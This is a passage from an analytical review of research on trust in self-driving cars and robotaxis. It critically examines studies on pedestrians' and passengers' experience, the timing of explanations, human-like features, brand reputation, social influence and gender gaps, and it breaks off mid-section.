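Many more people will encounter robotaxis as pedestrians than as passengers. Chang, Yi and colleagues studied 33 pedestrians in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*. The study took place at a 15-metre zebra crossing without traffic lights, in an area where Level 4 robotaxis operate. Each participant spent 20 minutes crossing as often as they judged safe. A Pony.ai car repeatedly drove past in the ordinary traffic in automated mode, with a safety driver who never had to intervene. Participants rated their trust before and after the session.

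Chang and colleagues report that trust rose, but their statistical model does not give an average increase. The model includes a score for how safe and comfortable participants felt when interacting with the cars. Each extra point on this score was associated with 0.69 more points of trust before the crossings and 0.82 more afterwards. The effect of time alone was not significant (p = 0.2), but this result means little because it applies to someone with an interaction score of zero, and the scale starts at 1.

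The researchers conclude that good experience strengthened the influence of people's earlier impressions. This is doubtful because participants answered the interaction questions after the crossings, together with the second trust questionnaire. Their answers may reflect how well the interaction went, or only the same good mood that influenced their trust ratings.

Pedestrians who reported more mistakes, such as crossing without looking, trusted the cars more. In the final model, mistakes were associated with trust both before and after the crossings, but not with the change in trust, so careless pedestrians may have been more trusting from the start. Chang and colleagues instead suggest that the cars earned these people's trust by always stopping for them. Either way, the combination is worrying, because a pedestrian who steps out without looking depends completely on the car detecting them.

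### When something goes wrong

The cars performed well in both Guangzhou projects, and both teams suggest future research on real failures. Avetisyan and colleagues showed that errors lower trust but did not follow participants through later drives to see whether trust recovered.

The passengers who thought aloud gave some evidence that trust recovers from small upsets. Twelve of them gave 26 explanations for a fall in trust, but only one passenger's trust declined over the whole ride. Eleven described sudden braking, swerving or lane changes, which often startled them. Two passengers said they expected abrupt manoeuvres from a robotaxi and that these did not affect their trust. An event may therefore damage trust less when passengers expect it, though two people are not much evidence.

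Walker and colleagues treat malfunctions, and recovery from them, as a necessary part of learning how far to trust a car. In their account, a driver relies on the system, watches what it does, judges whether relying on it was right, and adjusts their view of its abilities. A driver who takes over after a sensor fails and copes well learns that the sensor can fail and that the failure is manageable. They expect this sense of control to help drivers calibrate their trust, but offer the idea as a proposal to be tested. A robotaxi passenger can't take over, so recovery depends on the car and the company's remote staff. The same malfunction may therefore do more lasting harm to a passenger's trust than to a driver's.

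Drivers also learn little from a malfunction if they can't tell what caused it. DeGuzman and Donmez cite a survey in which 62% of people who used Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had seen it do something unexpected, but only 14% had seen this more than once. They suggest that drivers often cannot connect such an event to a particular limit of the system. In their own survey, owners who had learned about lane keeping by trial and error trusted it less than other owners. Owners who had consulted more sources also trusted it less, perhaps because they looked for information after the car had surprised them.

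### Why mileage is a poor measure of experience

Researchers usually measure experience by time or distance, such as 40 minutes or 15 kilometres. Walker and colleagues argue that they should instead count the different situations in which a person has seen the car perform. A driver who has watched a car hold its lane through a hundred wide motorway bends is still inexperienced, because the driver learns almost nothing new after the first. The driver's trust may be well calibrated for those bends but badly wrong for a narrow road with faded markings.

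By this standard, the ride studies gave people little experience. The Guangzhou rides took place in the late morning or afternoon, outside rush hour, and two passengers wondered how the taxi would cope with construction zones or heavy congestion. The pedestrians crossed repeatedly, but always at the same crossing. The gains in trust may be reasonable for those conditions, but neither study shows whether participants limited their trust to them.

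Varied experience matters most for rare events. If a robotaxi handles one ride in a thousand badly, 98% of people who take 20 rides will never see a bad one. Their trust would probably rise, just as it would if the rate were one in a hundred thousand. People can learn about rare failures from other sources, but that knowledge helps only while they remember it. In the on-road study of adaptive cruise control, drivers forgot the limits they had read about in the manual if they never encountered them on the road.

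Complex situations may also raise trust more than routine ones. *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, a study of trust across different kinds of automated transport, found that 12 of the 24 people who began with the automated car said their trust grew as they spent more time with it. One of them attributed much of the gain to seeing the car react to a complex situation before they could have.

Situations are harder to count than kilometres, because researchers have no agreed rule for where one situation ends and the next begins, as Walker and colleagues acknowledge. A situation also counts only if the person is watching. Passengers in the think-aloud study could not use their phones, whereas an ordinary robotaxi customer may read for the whole trip and learn little about the car except that it completed the journey.

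## Do explanations or human-like features raise trust?

A self-driving car can announce what it is about to do and why, so that passengers can learn something about it even when they aren't watching the road. Designers can also give the car a voice, a name or a face, hoping that people will trust it more if it seems human. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly in driving simulators and with fewer than a hundred people at a time.

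### What transparency means

*Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) follows Seong and Bisantz in defining transparency as the extent to which people have access to a system's inner processes and decisions. A self-driving car can show what it is doing, why, and how sure it is. When an ambulance approaches, "Stopping" gives the action and "Emergency vehicle approaching" gives the reason. A message about certainty might add that the sensors have probably identified an ambulance.

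Research teams label these messages differently. One calls the announcement of an action "how" information, while another calls it "what" information. A widely used scheme by Chen and colleagues has three levels: the machine's plan, its reasoning and its predicted outcome. Two studies of "transparency" may therefore have tested different messages. The driving experiments below focus on actions and reasons.

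### Telling drivers what the car is doing and why

In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a simulated car that braked by itself when a collision threatened. The students did the rest of the driving, so the system was at SAE Level 0. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

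Students who heard the reason gave the car higher ratings for how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described it. Their scores averaged 24.3, compared with 21.4 among students who heard no reason, a gap of almost 0.6 standard deviations. Koo and colleagues call the score machine acceptance and, in one place, a sign of trust. But none of the four ratings is about trust or willingness to use the car, and a person could call a car dominant without meaning it as a compliment.

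Students who heard the full message, with both action and reason, drifted over the edge of the road least often, 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only the action. But they also reported more negative feelings, such as anxiety. Koo and colleagues suggest that the longer message was too much to process while driving, and that "Car is braking" alone encouraged students to leave the driving to the car. The experiment suggests that drivers may dislike the message that helps them most, but the safety result is fragile because it was the only significant one among six measures of driving.

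### Explaining before or after the car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues, in *Look who's talking now*, measured trust directly and varied the timing of the explanation. Thirty-two people each took four drives of six to eight minutes in a simulated Level 4 car. On every drive the car made three unexpected but reasonable moves, such as changing its route or pulling over for the police. On one drive it gave no explanation. On two others, a neutral male voice explained each move, seven seconds before it on one and within a second after it on the other. On the remaining drive, the voice announced each move and asked for permission.

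Trust, measured with six questions, was significantly higher after the drive with early explanations than after any of the other drives. Late explanations did not raise trust. When Du and colleagues averaged the early and late conditions and compared them with no explanation, they found no significant difference (p = 0.48). A reviewer who coded this experiment simply as "explanation versus none" would therefore miss the benefit of early explanations.

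Timing may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Du and colleagues point out that Forster and colleagues found higher trust in a car that announced its actions in advance, while Körber and colleagues found no significant increase when a car explained a request to take over only afterwards. Participants in Körber's experiment did feel that they understood the system better, so understanding a car better does not necessarily lead people to trust it more. However, these experiments also differed in wording and level of automation.

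A weakness of Du's own comparison is that its table of events lists different events for each condition. The silent drive included a vehicle swerving ahead, while the drive with early explanations included an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car. If a swerving vehicle is more alarming than heavy traffic, part of the gap in trust comes from the events rather than the explanations.

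Asking for permission did not raise the trust scores, and participants thought the car that asked was less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted. But when they ranked the four drives by trust at the end, they put the permission drive about level with the early-explanation drive, and both above the other two. Du and colleagues suggest that people's own idea of trust may differ from the one in the questionnaire. Having a veto could make people feel safer without improving their opinion of the car's competence.

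*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a systematic review from Queensland University of Technology, covers 59 articles published between 2000 and April 2024. It similarly concludes that giving reasons works better than describing actions, and that cars should explain before acting, though the best timing is still unclear. It probably includes both experiments above, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. It recommends combining sound and images only when each adds something different, and using images alone otherwise. Koo's and Du's experiments used speech, however, and a passenger looking at a phone would miss a visual message.

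### Explanations that contain mistakes

A car's explanations can be wrong. Taylor and colleagues put 30 people in a simulated Level 3 car with a small humanoid robot that spoke about events on the road and sometimes asked the driver to take over. The robot was always accurate for half the drivers, and one in three of its statements was wrong for the other half. Each person took one drive with a robot that gave the event and the reason together, and one with a robot that gave the reason only on request.

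Taylor and colleagues measured trust by how often drivers complied with the takeover requests, which they were told they could refuse. With the robot that waited for requests, drivers who got inaccurate information complied less often than the others (p = 0.035). With the robot that explained everything at once, the two groups did not differ. Drivers who got inaccurate information also took longer to take over (2.45 seconds compared with 1.54).

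The difference in compliance rests on very few events. Drivers refused only nine of 240 requests. Working back from the published test statistics, those nine refusals appear to be distributed like this:

| | Accurate information (15 drivers) | Inaccurate information (15 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot explained everything at once | 2 | 3 |
| Robot gave reasons only on request | 0 | 4 |

An exact test of four drivers against none gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is weak evidence. Compliance is also an ambiguous sign of trust, because a driver might refuse to take over out of trust in the car's driving. Since both robots gave reasons, the experiment cannot show whether drivers trust a car more when it explains itself. It does suggest that few people want longer explanations. Nine of the 30 drivers never asked for more information, and only three asked about more than four events.

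Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, studied passengers, who had no driving to take over. Thirty-nine people wore a virtual-reality headset for three simulated rides of about four minutes in a Level 4 car. On one ride the spoken explanations were vague, so a cyclist was called a "vehicle" and a pedestrian a "road user", which hid any sensor errors. On the other two rides the explanations were specific. One ride had one wrong explanation out of 22, such as calling a car a van, and the other had 12 wrong out of 24, including a pedestrian announced as a cyclist and a green light described as switched off. The errors never affected how the car drove.

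| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Vague explanations | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

These ratings measure passengers' feelings about the ride, not trust itself. Passengers were significantly more anxious when half the explanations were wrong than on either of the other rides. A single error in 22 made no noticeable difference to anxiety or perceived safety, so vague explanations had no advantage over explanations with a realistic error rate. Omeiza and colleagues deliberately chose 50% as an unrealistic extreme. They call it a paradox that details engineers and remote operators need, such as a misidentified van, may only worry passengers.

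### What the meta-analyses of transparency found

The most favourable meta-analysis, by Sargent, Walter and Wickens (2023), covered 81 studies of many kinds of automation, according to *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023). *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a thesis that Wickens co-supervised, gives the pooled effects, which appear to be in standard deviations.

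| Effect of more transparency on | All tasks | Routine operation | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of people who work with automated advice, adds that Sargent and colleagues found a medium-sized gain in speed. On average, then, transparency raised trust and improved performance, but when the automation failed, trust and dependence rose most and errors fell least. People may forgive a failure they understand. A display full of information may also reassure them when they should be taking over, which would be dangerous in a Level 2 or Level 3 car.

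Rajabiyazdi's own meta-analysis, still in progress when she presented it in 2023, was much less favourable. Its entry rules were stricter, accepting only randomised experiments that compared giving people a piece of information with withholding it. Of the 46 that qualified, 30 measured performance, and these gave little evidence that transparency helps in general. About 38 experiments, some of them among those 30, measured trust, but Rajabiyazdi had not yet pooled their results or checked for publication bias. The two meta-analyses reach different conclusions about performance, and only the one by Sargent and colleagues reports a result for trust.

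*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) covers AI in general and includes 90 of the 1,305 papers found. Atf and Lewis examined trust but not performance. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), which means the two share about 4% of their variation. This is weak by the scale in the paper, though they call it moderate in their abstract. The effect that Sargent and colleagues found for trust is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.38, or 14% shared variation.

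Atf and Lewis also report a τ² of 0.009, which puts most true correlations between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. This means explanations have almost no relationship with trust in some settings, while in others the relationship is about as strong as Sargent's average suggests. Atf and Lewis count 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust through interviews, observation or other qualitative methods, and it is unclear how such studies yielded correlations.

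Questionnaire overlap could also inflate this kind of correlation, since some trust scales, such as Körber's, include a statement about transparency. Experiments that add or remove an explanation avoid part of this problem because the researchers control how transparent the system is instead of asking respondents to rate it.

### When an explanation should lower trust

An explanation can reduce trust by revealing a mistake, as in Omeiza's ride with 12 wrong explanations. Displaying uncertainty can also reduce trust, according to work by Stowers and colleagues cited by Taylor and colleagues. But in an experiment by Beller and colleagues, cited by Du and colleagues, drivers who saw the car's uncertainty trusted it more. Perhaps people trust a machine more when it is open about its limits, if it otherwise performs well.

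Explanations also add to drivers' workload, because a message takes time to hear and understand, and drivers may need that time for the road. Taylor and colleagues describe research in which people under time pressure received the plan, the reasoning and the expected outcome all at once. Their trust rose, but their awareness of the situation and their performance were worse than when they received only the plan and the expected outcome. Passengers at Level 4 have no driving task, so too many messages would annoy them but not endanger them.

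A loss of trust improves calibration if passengers had trusted the car too much. A passenger whose car announces a pedestrian as a cyclist, and a green light as switched off, has good reason to doubt it. The errors in Omeiza's simulator were harmless only because the researchers designed them to be. On a real road, a car that misidentified half of what it detected would probably drive badly before long, and a vague explanation that hid the errors would leave passengers trusting it too much.

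An average effect on trust cannot show whether explanations improve calibration, the match between people's trust and a car's reliability. Suppose an explanation raises trust in a reliable car by one point and lowers trust in an unreliable car by one point. The average change is zero, even though the explanation has done what it should. If it raises trust in both cars by one point, the average also rises by one point, but people are no better at telling the cars apart. The right test is whether explanations widen the gap in trust between reliable and unreliable cars.

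*Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a study of automated assistance in decision-making, cites the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues as evidence that transparency helps people match their trust to a system's reliability. Experiments that varied both transparency and reliability give little support for this:

- In a simulated task with uncrewed vehicles, described in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people trusted the more reliable advice more (3.14 compared with 2.30). Raising transparency from medium to high did not change trust or widen the gap, though it cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds and reduced workload.
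- Hussein and colleagues, whom Short cites, found that both reliability and transparency raised trust, but each did so separately.
- Wright and colleagues, also cited by Short, compared systems that were right 67% and 100% of the time and again found no combined effect.
- Kaltenbach and Dolgov found that transparency did make trust depend more on reliability, in a simulated coffee factory.

None of these tasks involved riding in a car. A passenger can also see and feel how the car drives, which may matter more than any message. In Short's own experiments, 208 and 163 people decided whether to close a school because of a snow forecast. Participants trusted the forecasts highly whether or not they could see the underlying data. They may be used to relying on weather forecasts, while few people yet have that habit with robotaxis.

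### Voices, faces and names

Unlike explanations, human-like features, which researchers call anthropomorphism, need not tell the passenger anything about the driving. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?* reports a near-zero average effect on trust across 70 effect sizes and 5,903 participants (standardised mean difference 0.04, not statistically significant). The average effect was positive for auditory features such as a human voice (0.30) and negative for visual features (−0.48).

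The overall average therefore describes neither group well. If every effect size belonged to one group or the other, an average of 0.04 would mean that auditory features had about two-thirds of the weight. The visual average would then be based on perhaps 23 effect sizes, or fewer if some interfaces combined a face with a voice.

The abstract of the preprint's second version recommends auditory over visual features, but it gives no confidence interval for either average and no test of the difference between them. The averages differ by 0.78, which would be significant at the 5% level if the standard error of the difference were below about 0.40. That is plausible for groups of this size, but it depends on how much results vary among the studies within each group. Finding that one average is significant and the other is not would not show that the difference between them is significant.

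Even a significant gap between studies of voices and studies of faces would not show that voices raise trust more, because the studies may also differ in the type of car, the task or the questionnaire. Spoken interfaces also tend to give information, so people may trust a talking car more than a silent one because it announces its next manoeuvre rather than because it sounds human.

Research on explanations has the same problem, since the cars in Koo's and Du's experiments used a human-sounding voice and the control cars were silent. Du's late explanations came in the same voice as the early ones but did not raise trust. This partial check suggests that a voice alone was not enough and that useful information at the right time made the difference. A cleaner experiment would give every passenger the same words, either as text, in a robotic voice or in a natural voice.

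Some researchers think that a little human-likeness raises trust but too much lowers it. They distinguish superficial human-likeness, which is roughly looking or sounding like a person, from deep human-likeness, which is seeming to think or feel like one. In a survey of 451 people about shared automated vehicles, *Deep versus superficial anthropomorphism* found that superficial human-likeness was associated with more trust. Deep human-likeness was associated with less trust, but this result was not significant in the whole sample. The meta-analysis found no significant difference between the two kinds.

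*Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* tested two human-like features in an experiment with 84 people. An in-car agent called some drivers by name, expressed emotions to others, did both for a third group and neither for a fourth. The researchers expected each feature to raise trust on its own but the combination to backfire, because a machine that seems to have a mind can unsettle people. Drivers who got both features were indeed more likely to see the agent as capable of having feelings.

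Outside cars, the evidence for human-likeness is stronger. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, pooled 62 studies with 18,878 people and found a moderate positive correlation between trust and human-like appearance, movement, personality and voice. The difference from cars may arise because chatbots and companion robots exist to interact with people, so their manner affects how well they do their job, whereas a friendly face on a robotaxi's dashboard doesn't show that it brakes well. Differences in method may also matter. A correlation can arise because people who already like a machine rate it as more human, and an experiment that adds a face to the car for half the participants is less open to that problem.

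Differences between studies make it hard to draw further conclusions. *In-Vehicle Virtual Agents* (2025), a review of human-like agents in cars, found that researchers disagree about what counts as anthropomorphism, how to build it into an agent and how to measure its effects. A dashboard robot, a cartoon face on a screen and a recorded voice can all be called anthropomorphic.

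## Do the company's reputation, the authorities and other people's opinions matter?

Few passengers can judge a self-driving car's software, but they may know the company that built it, have an opinion of the authority that allows it on the road, and have heard what their friends think of it.

### The same car from a different maker

Kraus, Forster and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of brand in *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*, an online study in which 519 people read about the same Level 3 system under different brand names. The researchers had sorted six car brands into groups with below-average, average and above-average reputations, and told each participant that the system came from one of these groups. Participants also read a one-page report of an invented test in which the system had proved either very reliable or not very reliable. Both the brand and the report influenced trust.

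The "two routes" come from the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people judge a message either by thinking about its content or by relying on a simple cue, such as a well-known name. In line with the theory, participants who enjoy thinking hard relied more on the reliability report than others did, but this does not show that the others relied more on the brand.

The system was the same under every brand name, so it deserved equal trust under each. The brand therefore made at least some participants' trust less well calibrated. Outside an experiment, a brand name can be useful evidence, because companies' systems do differ. *Performance Expectations of Branded Autonomous Vehicles* (Celmer, 2018) compares two automatic parking features. Tesla's took about three actions to start, while BMW's required the driver to hold down a button until the car had parked.

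*Calibration of Trust Expectancies in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Forster, Kraus and colleagues, 2018) also studied brand and reliability information online, along with introductory videos. Three of its four authors also wrote the 2019 paper, so the two papers may describe the same participants. A reviewer would need to check this before counting them as two experiments.

*Identifying Factors that Influence Trust* (Carlson, Desai and colleagues, 2013) drew a starker contrast by describing a driverless car to 355 Americans and Canadians as either a Google car or the product of a small start-up. According to Celmer, participants trusted the well-known company's car more. But in the statements Celmer quotes, the researchers asked people directly whether they trusted the machine because Google had made it, or would trust it less if a lesser-known company had. Such questions invite people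 to agree that the brand matters. Comparing how much the two groups trusted the car would be a better test.

The same respondents also rated how much each of 28 factors would influence their trust, from 1 to 7.

| Factor | Rank | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the car's past performance | 1 | 5.98 |
| Credibility of the engineers who designed it | 6 | 5.69 |
| Reputation of the car | 11 | 5.49 |
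| Reputation of the manufacturer | 19 | 5.27 |
| A friend's checks of the car's route and driving | 24 | 4.73 |
| Popularity of the car | 27 | 3.38 |

The manufacturer's reputation mattered more than its nineteenth place suggests. Its rating was only 0.71 points below the top one, about half a standard deviation. The credibility of the engineers, which ranked sixth, is arguably part of a company's reputation too.

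None of the five acceptance meta-analyses compared earlier lists the maker's reputation among its main findings. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the experiments by Kraus and Carlson, neither of which included a ride. In the experiment by Avetisyan and colleagues, information about safety changed people's trust before they watched the car drive but made no significant difference afterwards. A company's reputation may likewise matter most to people who have never been in the car.

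### Which companies people expect to do well

Celmer asked 99 Americans to imagine riding in a driverless car as a pedestrian crossed the road in front of it. They ranked 12 brands by how safely they expected each company's car to behave, with 1 as the safest, so the rankings measure expected safety rather than trust. The table shows seven of the brands.

| Brand | Average rank | People who ranked it first |
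|---|---|---|
| BMW | 4.07 | 14 |
| Mercedes | 4.23 | 13 |
| Tesla | 4.64 | 37 |
| Volvo | 5.24 | 15 |
| Toyota | 5.92 | 5 |
| Honda | 6.14 | 8 |
| Chrysler | 8.92 | 1 |

Tesla received by far the most first places but only the third-best average rank. The 62 people who did not put it first ranked it 6.8 on average, around the middle of the list. People disagreed about Tesla much more than about BMW, which a reviewer who recorded only the averages would miss. The differences among the top four brands were not statistically significant.

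In *Brand Perception and Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Brands in Japan* (Akahoshi, Shintani and colleagues, 2025), 51 people aged 18 to 30 each named three companies they would trust to build their automated car and three they would not. Three Japanese companies received about three-quarters of the trust votes. About half of the distrust votes went to companies the participant did not know at all. Some of these votes may express little real distrust, because participants had to name three companies and could simply pick unknown ones.

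The two surveys differ on familiarity. The Japanese participants tended to trust brands they knew, whereas Celmer found that Americans expected cars from the brands they most associated with the word "familiar" to be less safe. The choice of brands may explain this. All of Celmer's 12 were established names, so "familiar" may have distinguished everyday makes from expensive ones. The Japanese list of 25 included foreign companies and start-ups that many participants had never heard of. Familiarity may therefore help a new company but do little for one that is already well known.

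The American and Japanese findings also differ on luxury. BMW and Mercedes came top in the American ranking, and some respondents gave quality or luxury as the reason for their first choice. Participants in Japan associated words such as "honest" and "responsible" more with trusted brands than with distrusted ones, but this was not true of luxury. The samples were 99 and 51 people, so these differences could come from who happened to answer.

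### Trust in companies and governments

Kaufman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 1,457 young adults, mostly American students, how much they trusted carmakers and technology companies in general, as well as the government. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict, from 130 survey answers and scores, who had high trust in automated vehicles. Trust in technology companies was the 8th most important predictor, trust in carmakers the 10th and trust in the government the 14th.

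Trust in technology companies averaged 3.09 out of 5 among people with high trust in the vehicles and 2.19 among people with low trust. This gap of 0.91 standard deviations was the only large one among the three institutions. It may have been the largest because the survey described the vehicles as using artificial intelligence and special cameras, and named no carmaker. Even the high-trust group was only about neutral towards technology companies, so many people seem to trust the cars without having much trust in the companies.

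Kaufman and colleagues also ran the model with some of the answers left out. Accuracy is the share of people the model sorted correctly into high or low trust, adjusted for the size of the two groups, so guessing would score 50%.

| Answers in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 85.8% |
| Only beliefs about risks and benefits | 84.6% |
| Everything except those beliefs | 73.8% |

When the model left out beliefs about risks and benefits, trust in technology companies and trust in carmakers became the two strongest predictors of trust in self-driving cars. But adding all the other factors, including trust in institutions, to a model that already had those beliefs raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Trust in companies therefore adds little predictive information beyond those beliefs. People who trust a company may trust its cars because they expect them to be safer and more useful.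 A generally favourable attitude to self-driving cars and the companies that make them would produce the same pattern.

Kaufman and colleagues offer two explanations for the link between trust in institutions and trust in self-driving cars. People may recognise that the vehicles will work well only if the companies and regulators behind them do. Or some people may trust more easily than others, in which case trust in institutions is a sign of a trusting character and not a cause of trust in the cars. A survey could help to separate the two by also asking about trust in unrelated institutions, such as banks or hospitals. If trust in carmakers still predicted trust in the vehicles among people who trust banks equally, a trusting character would be a poor explanation.

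The evidence on regulators is even thinner. "The government" is a broad term, and someone who dislikes the current government may think well of the office that tests and licenses vehicles. Some studies, such as the taxi surveys in Newcastle and Toronto, also count trust in the authorities as part of trust in the car. Correlating trust in regulators with a measure like that would partly mean correlating it with itself.

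### Reputation in trust between people

Researchers have studied the role of reputation for much longer in trust between people than in trust in self-driving cars. In *How and why humans trust*, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023) pooled 338 studies of trust between people. In experiments, people trusted someone with a good reputation more than someone with a poor one, by 0.37 standard deviations on average across 17 results. Of ten factors the experiments tested, only reputation and closeness (0.22) had statistically significant effects.

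The evidence that reputation matters is weaker than it looks, because the 17 results varied far more than chance would explain. Counting only sampling error, as in a fixed-effect model, reproduces the published 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.51. Including the true differences between studies widens the interval to roughly −0.02 to 0.76, which includes zero.

Reputation was not outstanding in the correlational studies either:

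| Feature of the person trusted | Correlation with trust | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.48 | 2 |
| Expertise | 0.41 | 14 |
| Reliability | 0.32 | 11 |
| Performance | 0.28 | 7 |
| Reputation | 0.27 | 4 |
| Reputation, supervisors only | 0.52 | 9 |
| Reputation, subordinates only | 0.18 | 2 |

The difference between supervisors and subordinates may be relevant to cars, because a robotaxi passenger depends on the car much as employees depend on supervisors they cannot overrule. If reputation matters more to people in the weaker position, it could matter more at Level 4 than at Level 2, where the driver can still take over. However, this is an analogy, and the figure for subordinates comes from only two samples.

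Reputation may also affect trust in cars differently from trust in people. A person's reputation is about that person, but a carmaker's usually comes from its ordinary cars, which are a poor guide to its driving software. Some of the experiments with people also gave more specific information than a good or bad name, using hypothetical scenarios in which others had seen the person act dishonestly or altruistically. The equivalent for a car would be a description of how it had driven.

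### Whether one company's failure harms the others

A crash or scandal at one company might lower trust in every self-driving car, or only in that company's. The data-leak experiments by Sun and colleagues partly test this, although they were designed to study privacy. After reading about a hacked company and a careful one, ordinary drivers had little trust in the hacked company's cars. But they trusted the careful company's cars no less than they had trusted self-driving cars in general a day earlier.

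The scandal therefore did not spread to a company with a good record on the same issue. But the experiment may underestimate how far scandals spread. Sun and colleagues told participants exactly how the careful company protected its data, whereas the public rarely knows how robotaxi companies differ in their safety practices. If any participants rated the careful company before reading about the leak, the leak could not have affected those ratings. A death on the road also differs from a leak because people may blame it on the technology itself.

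Opposition to automated vehicles fell among San Francisco's voters over the same period that a robotaxi company with a bad record left the city. This may hint at how one company's reputation affects the others outside the laboratory. If the company had damaged the others' reputations, its departure would have helped them. But residents were also getting used to the remaining cars, which could explain the fall. A better test would ask the same people about several named companies before and after one of them had an accident, and compare their answers with those from a country where the accident made little news.

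### What other people think

In the survey by Sun and colleagues, trust was most strongly linked to social influence, which is a person's belief that people important to them approve of using the vehicle. The correlation was 0.79 among ordinary drivers and 0.70 among people who work in the industry.

The link between social influence and trust remained strong when perceived safety risk was held constant, with a partial correlation of about 0.64 in both groups, calculated from the published figures. The link between safety risk and trust weakens more when social influence is held constant, from −0.69 to −0.42 among ordinary drivers and from −0.47 to −0.32 among industry employees. Surprisingly, the partial correlation between social influence and trust was the same for industry employees as for ordinary drivers, even though industry employees can draw on their own knowledge. Either colleagues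 influence them as much as friends influence other people, or the correlation reflects something other than influence.

The scales for trust and for others' approval may measure nearly the same thing. If each had a reliability of 0.85, the highest expected correlation between them would be 0.85, and an observed correlation of 0.79 would imply a true correlation of 0.93. People may also guess what their friends think from their own opinion, especially about a product that few of their friends have used. In that case, trust would lead people to believe that others approve, rather than the reverse.

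When Carlson's respondents rated 28 factors that might influence their trust, a friend's checks of the car came 24th and the car's popularity 27th. People may not know, or may not like to admit, how much others influence them. Kaufman and colleagues note that people are bad at explaining judgements such as trust. If so, asking people directly is a poor way to measure the influence of friends, and of manufacturers too.

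Research on trust between people gives another reason to be careful with the 0.79. Across 13 samples, belonging to the same group as another person correlated at 0.57 with trusting them. In experiments, people trusted members of their own group only 0.21 standard deviations more than outsiders, a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10 and not statistically significant. A social factor can therefore have a strong correlation with trust in questionnaires but a weak effect in experiments. To learn how much other people's opinions affect trust in self-driving cars, researchers could randomly assign participants to see favourable or unfavourable opinions of the same car. They would also need to vary whether those opinions came from strangers, friends or people who had ridden in it, since a friend's account of a ride is evidence about the car as well as social pressure.

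## Do age, gender and personality predict trust?

Polls regularly find that men are more willing than women to ride in a self-driving car, and that younger people are more willing than older people. In Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi*, a July 2025 survey of 1,542 adults, 58% of men and 31% of women said they would be likely to try a service such as Waymo. The Washington Times (2019) reported similar gender gaps in two earlier surveys. The motoring club AAA found that 79% of women and 62% of men feared riding in a driverless car, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 30% of men and 14% of women would feel comfortable in one.

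These polls measured willingness to ride, fear and comfort, not trust. Academic studies of trust and of intention to use find much smaller gaps. The table gives all the gaps in standard deviations. Converting the percentages assumes that attitudes are normally distributed and that men and women use the same cut-off when they answer.

| Source | Outcome | Women | Men | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
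| Marist Poll | Likely to try a robotaxi | 31% | 58% | 0.70 |
| MIT, in The Washington Times | Comfortable in a self-driving car | 14% | 30% | 0.54 |
| AAA, in The Washington Times | Afraid to ride | 79% | 62% | 0.50 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | High trust | 41% | 54% | 0.34 |
| Wiefel, pooled | Intention to use | – | – | 0.16 |
| Saravanos, beliefs held constant | Intention to use | – | – | 0.06 |

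The percentages for Kaufman and colleagues are estimates from their published group averages, and they compare women with everyone else.

Adjustment cannot explain why the Marist gap is four times Wiefel's, because only the last row adjusts for what people believe about the cars. Marist asked Americans about driverless taxis, while Wiefel averaged studies from many places, mostly about private cars. *The gender gap in the acceptance of automated vehicles in Europe*, a study of 8,412 drivers, cites some earlier research that found women more willing than men, and such results pull an average towards zero. Newspapers also have more reason to report a large gap than a small one. A San Francisco poll, described in Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, found men only somewhat more favourable than women.

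The gender gap also depends on which danger people have in mind. USC Schaeffer, a policy research centre, found that women in Los Angeles were less likely than men to see any form of transport as safe from harassment or crime, but the difference was much smaller for Waymo than for Uber and Lyft, whose cars have human drivers. Still, InsideEVs' *How America feels about robotaxis* reports that 69% of women outside Waymo's service areas were more concerned about the safety of driverless cars than about harassment or assault by a human driver. Inside those areas the figure was 56%, which may reflect familiarity with the cars or the kind of people who live in the cities Waymo chose.

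### How beliefs carry the difference

The coefficients in Saravanos's model of intention to use a Level 3 car were −0.030 for being female and −0.023 for age. The first amounts to a gap of 0.06 standard deviations between men and women. The second amounts to about 0.08 between drivers aged 18 to 22 and those aged 56 to 69. These figures compare people who gave the same answers about usefulness, enjoyment, social influence, ease of use and support. A poll compares men and women as they are, with all their differences in belief. The two gaps are related in this way:

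total gap = direct gap + (gap in a belief × effect of that belief on the outcome), with one such product for each belief

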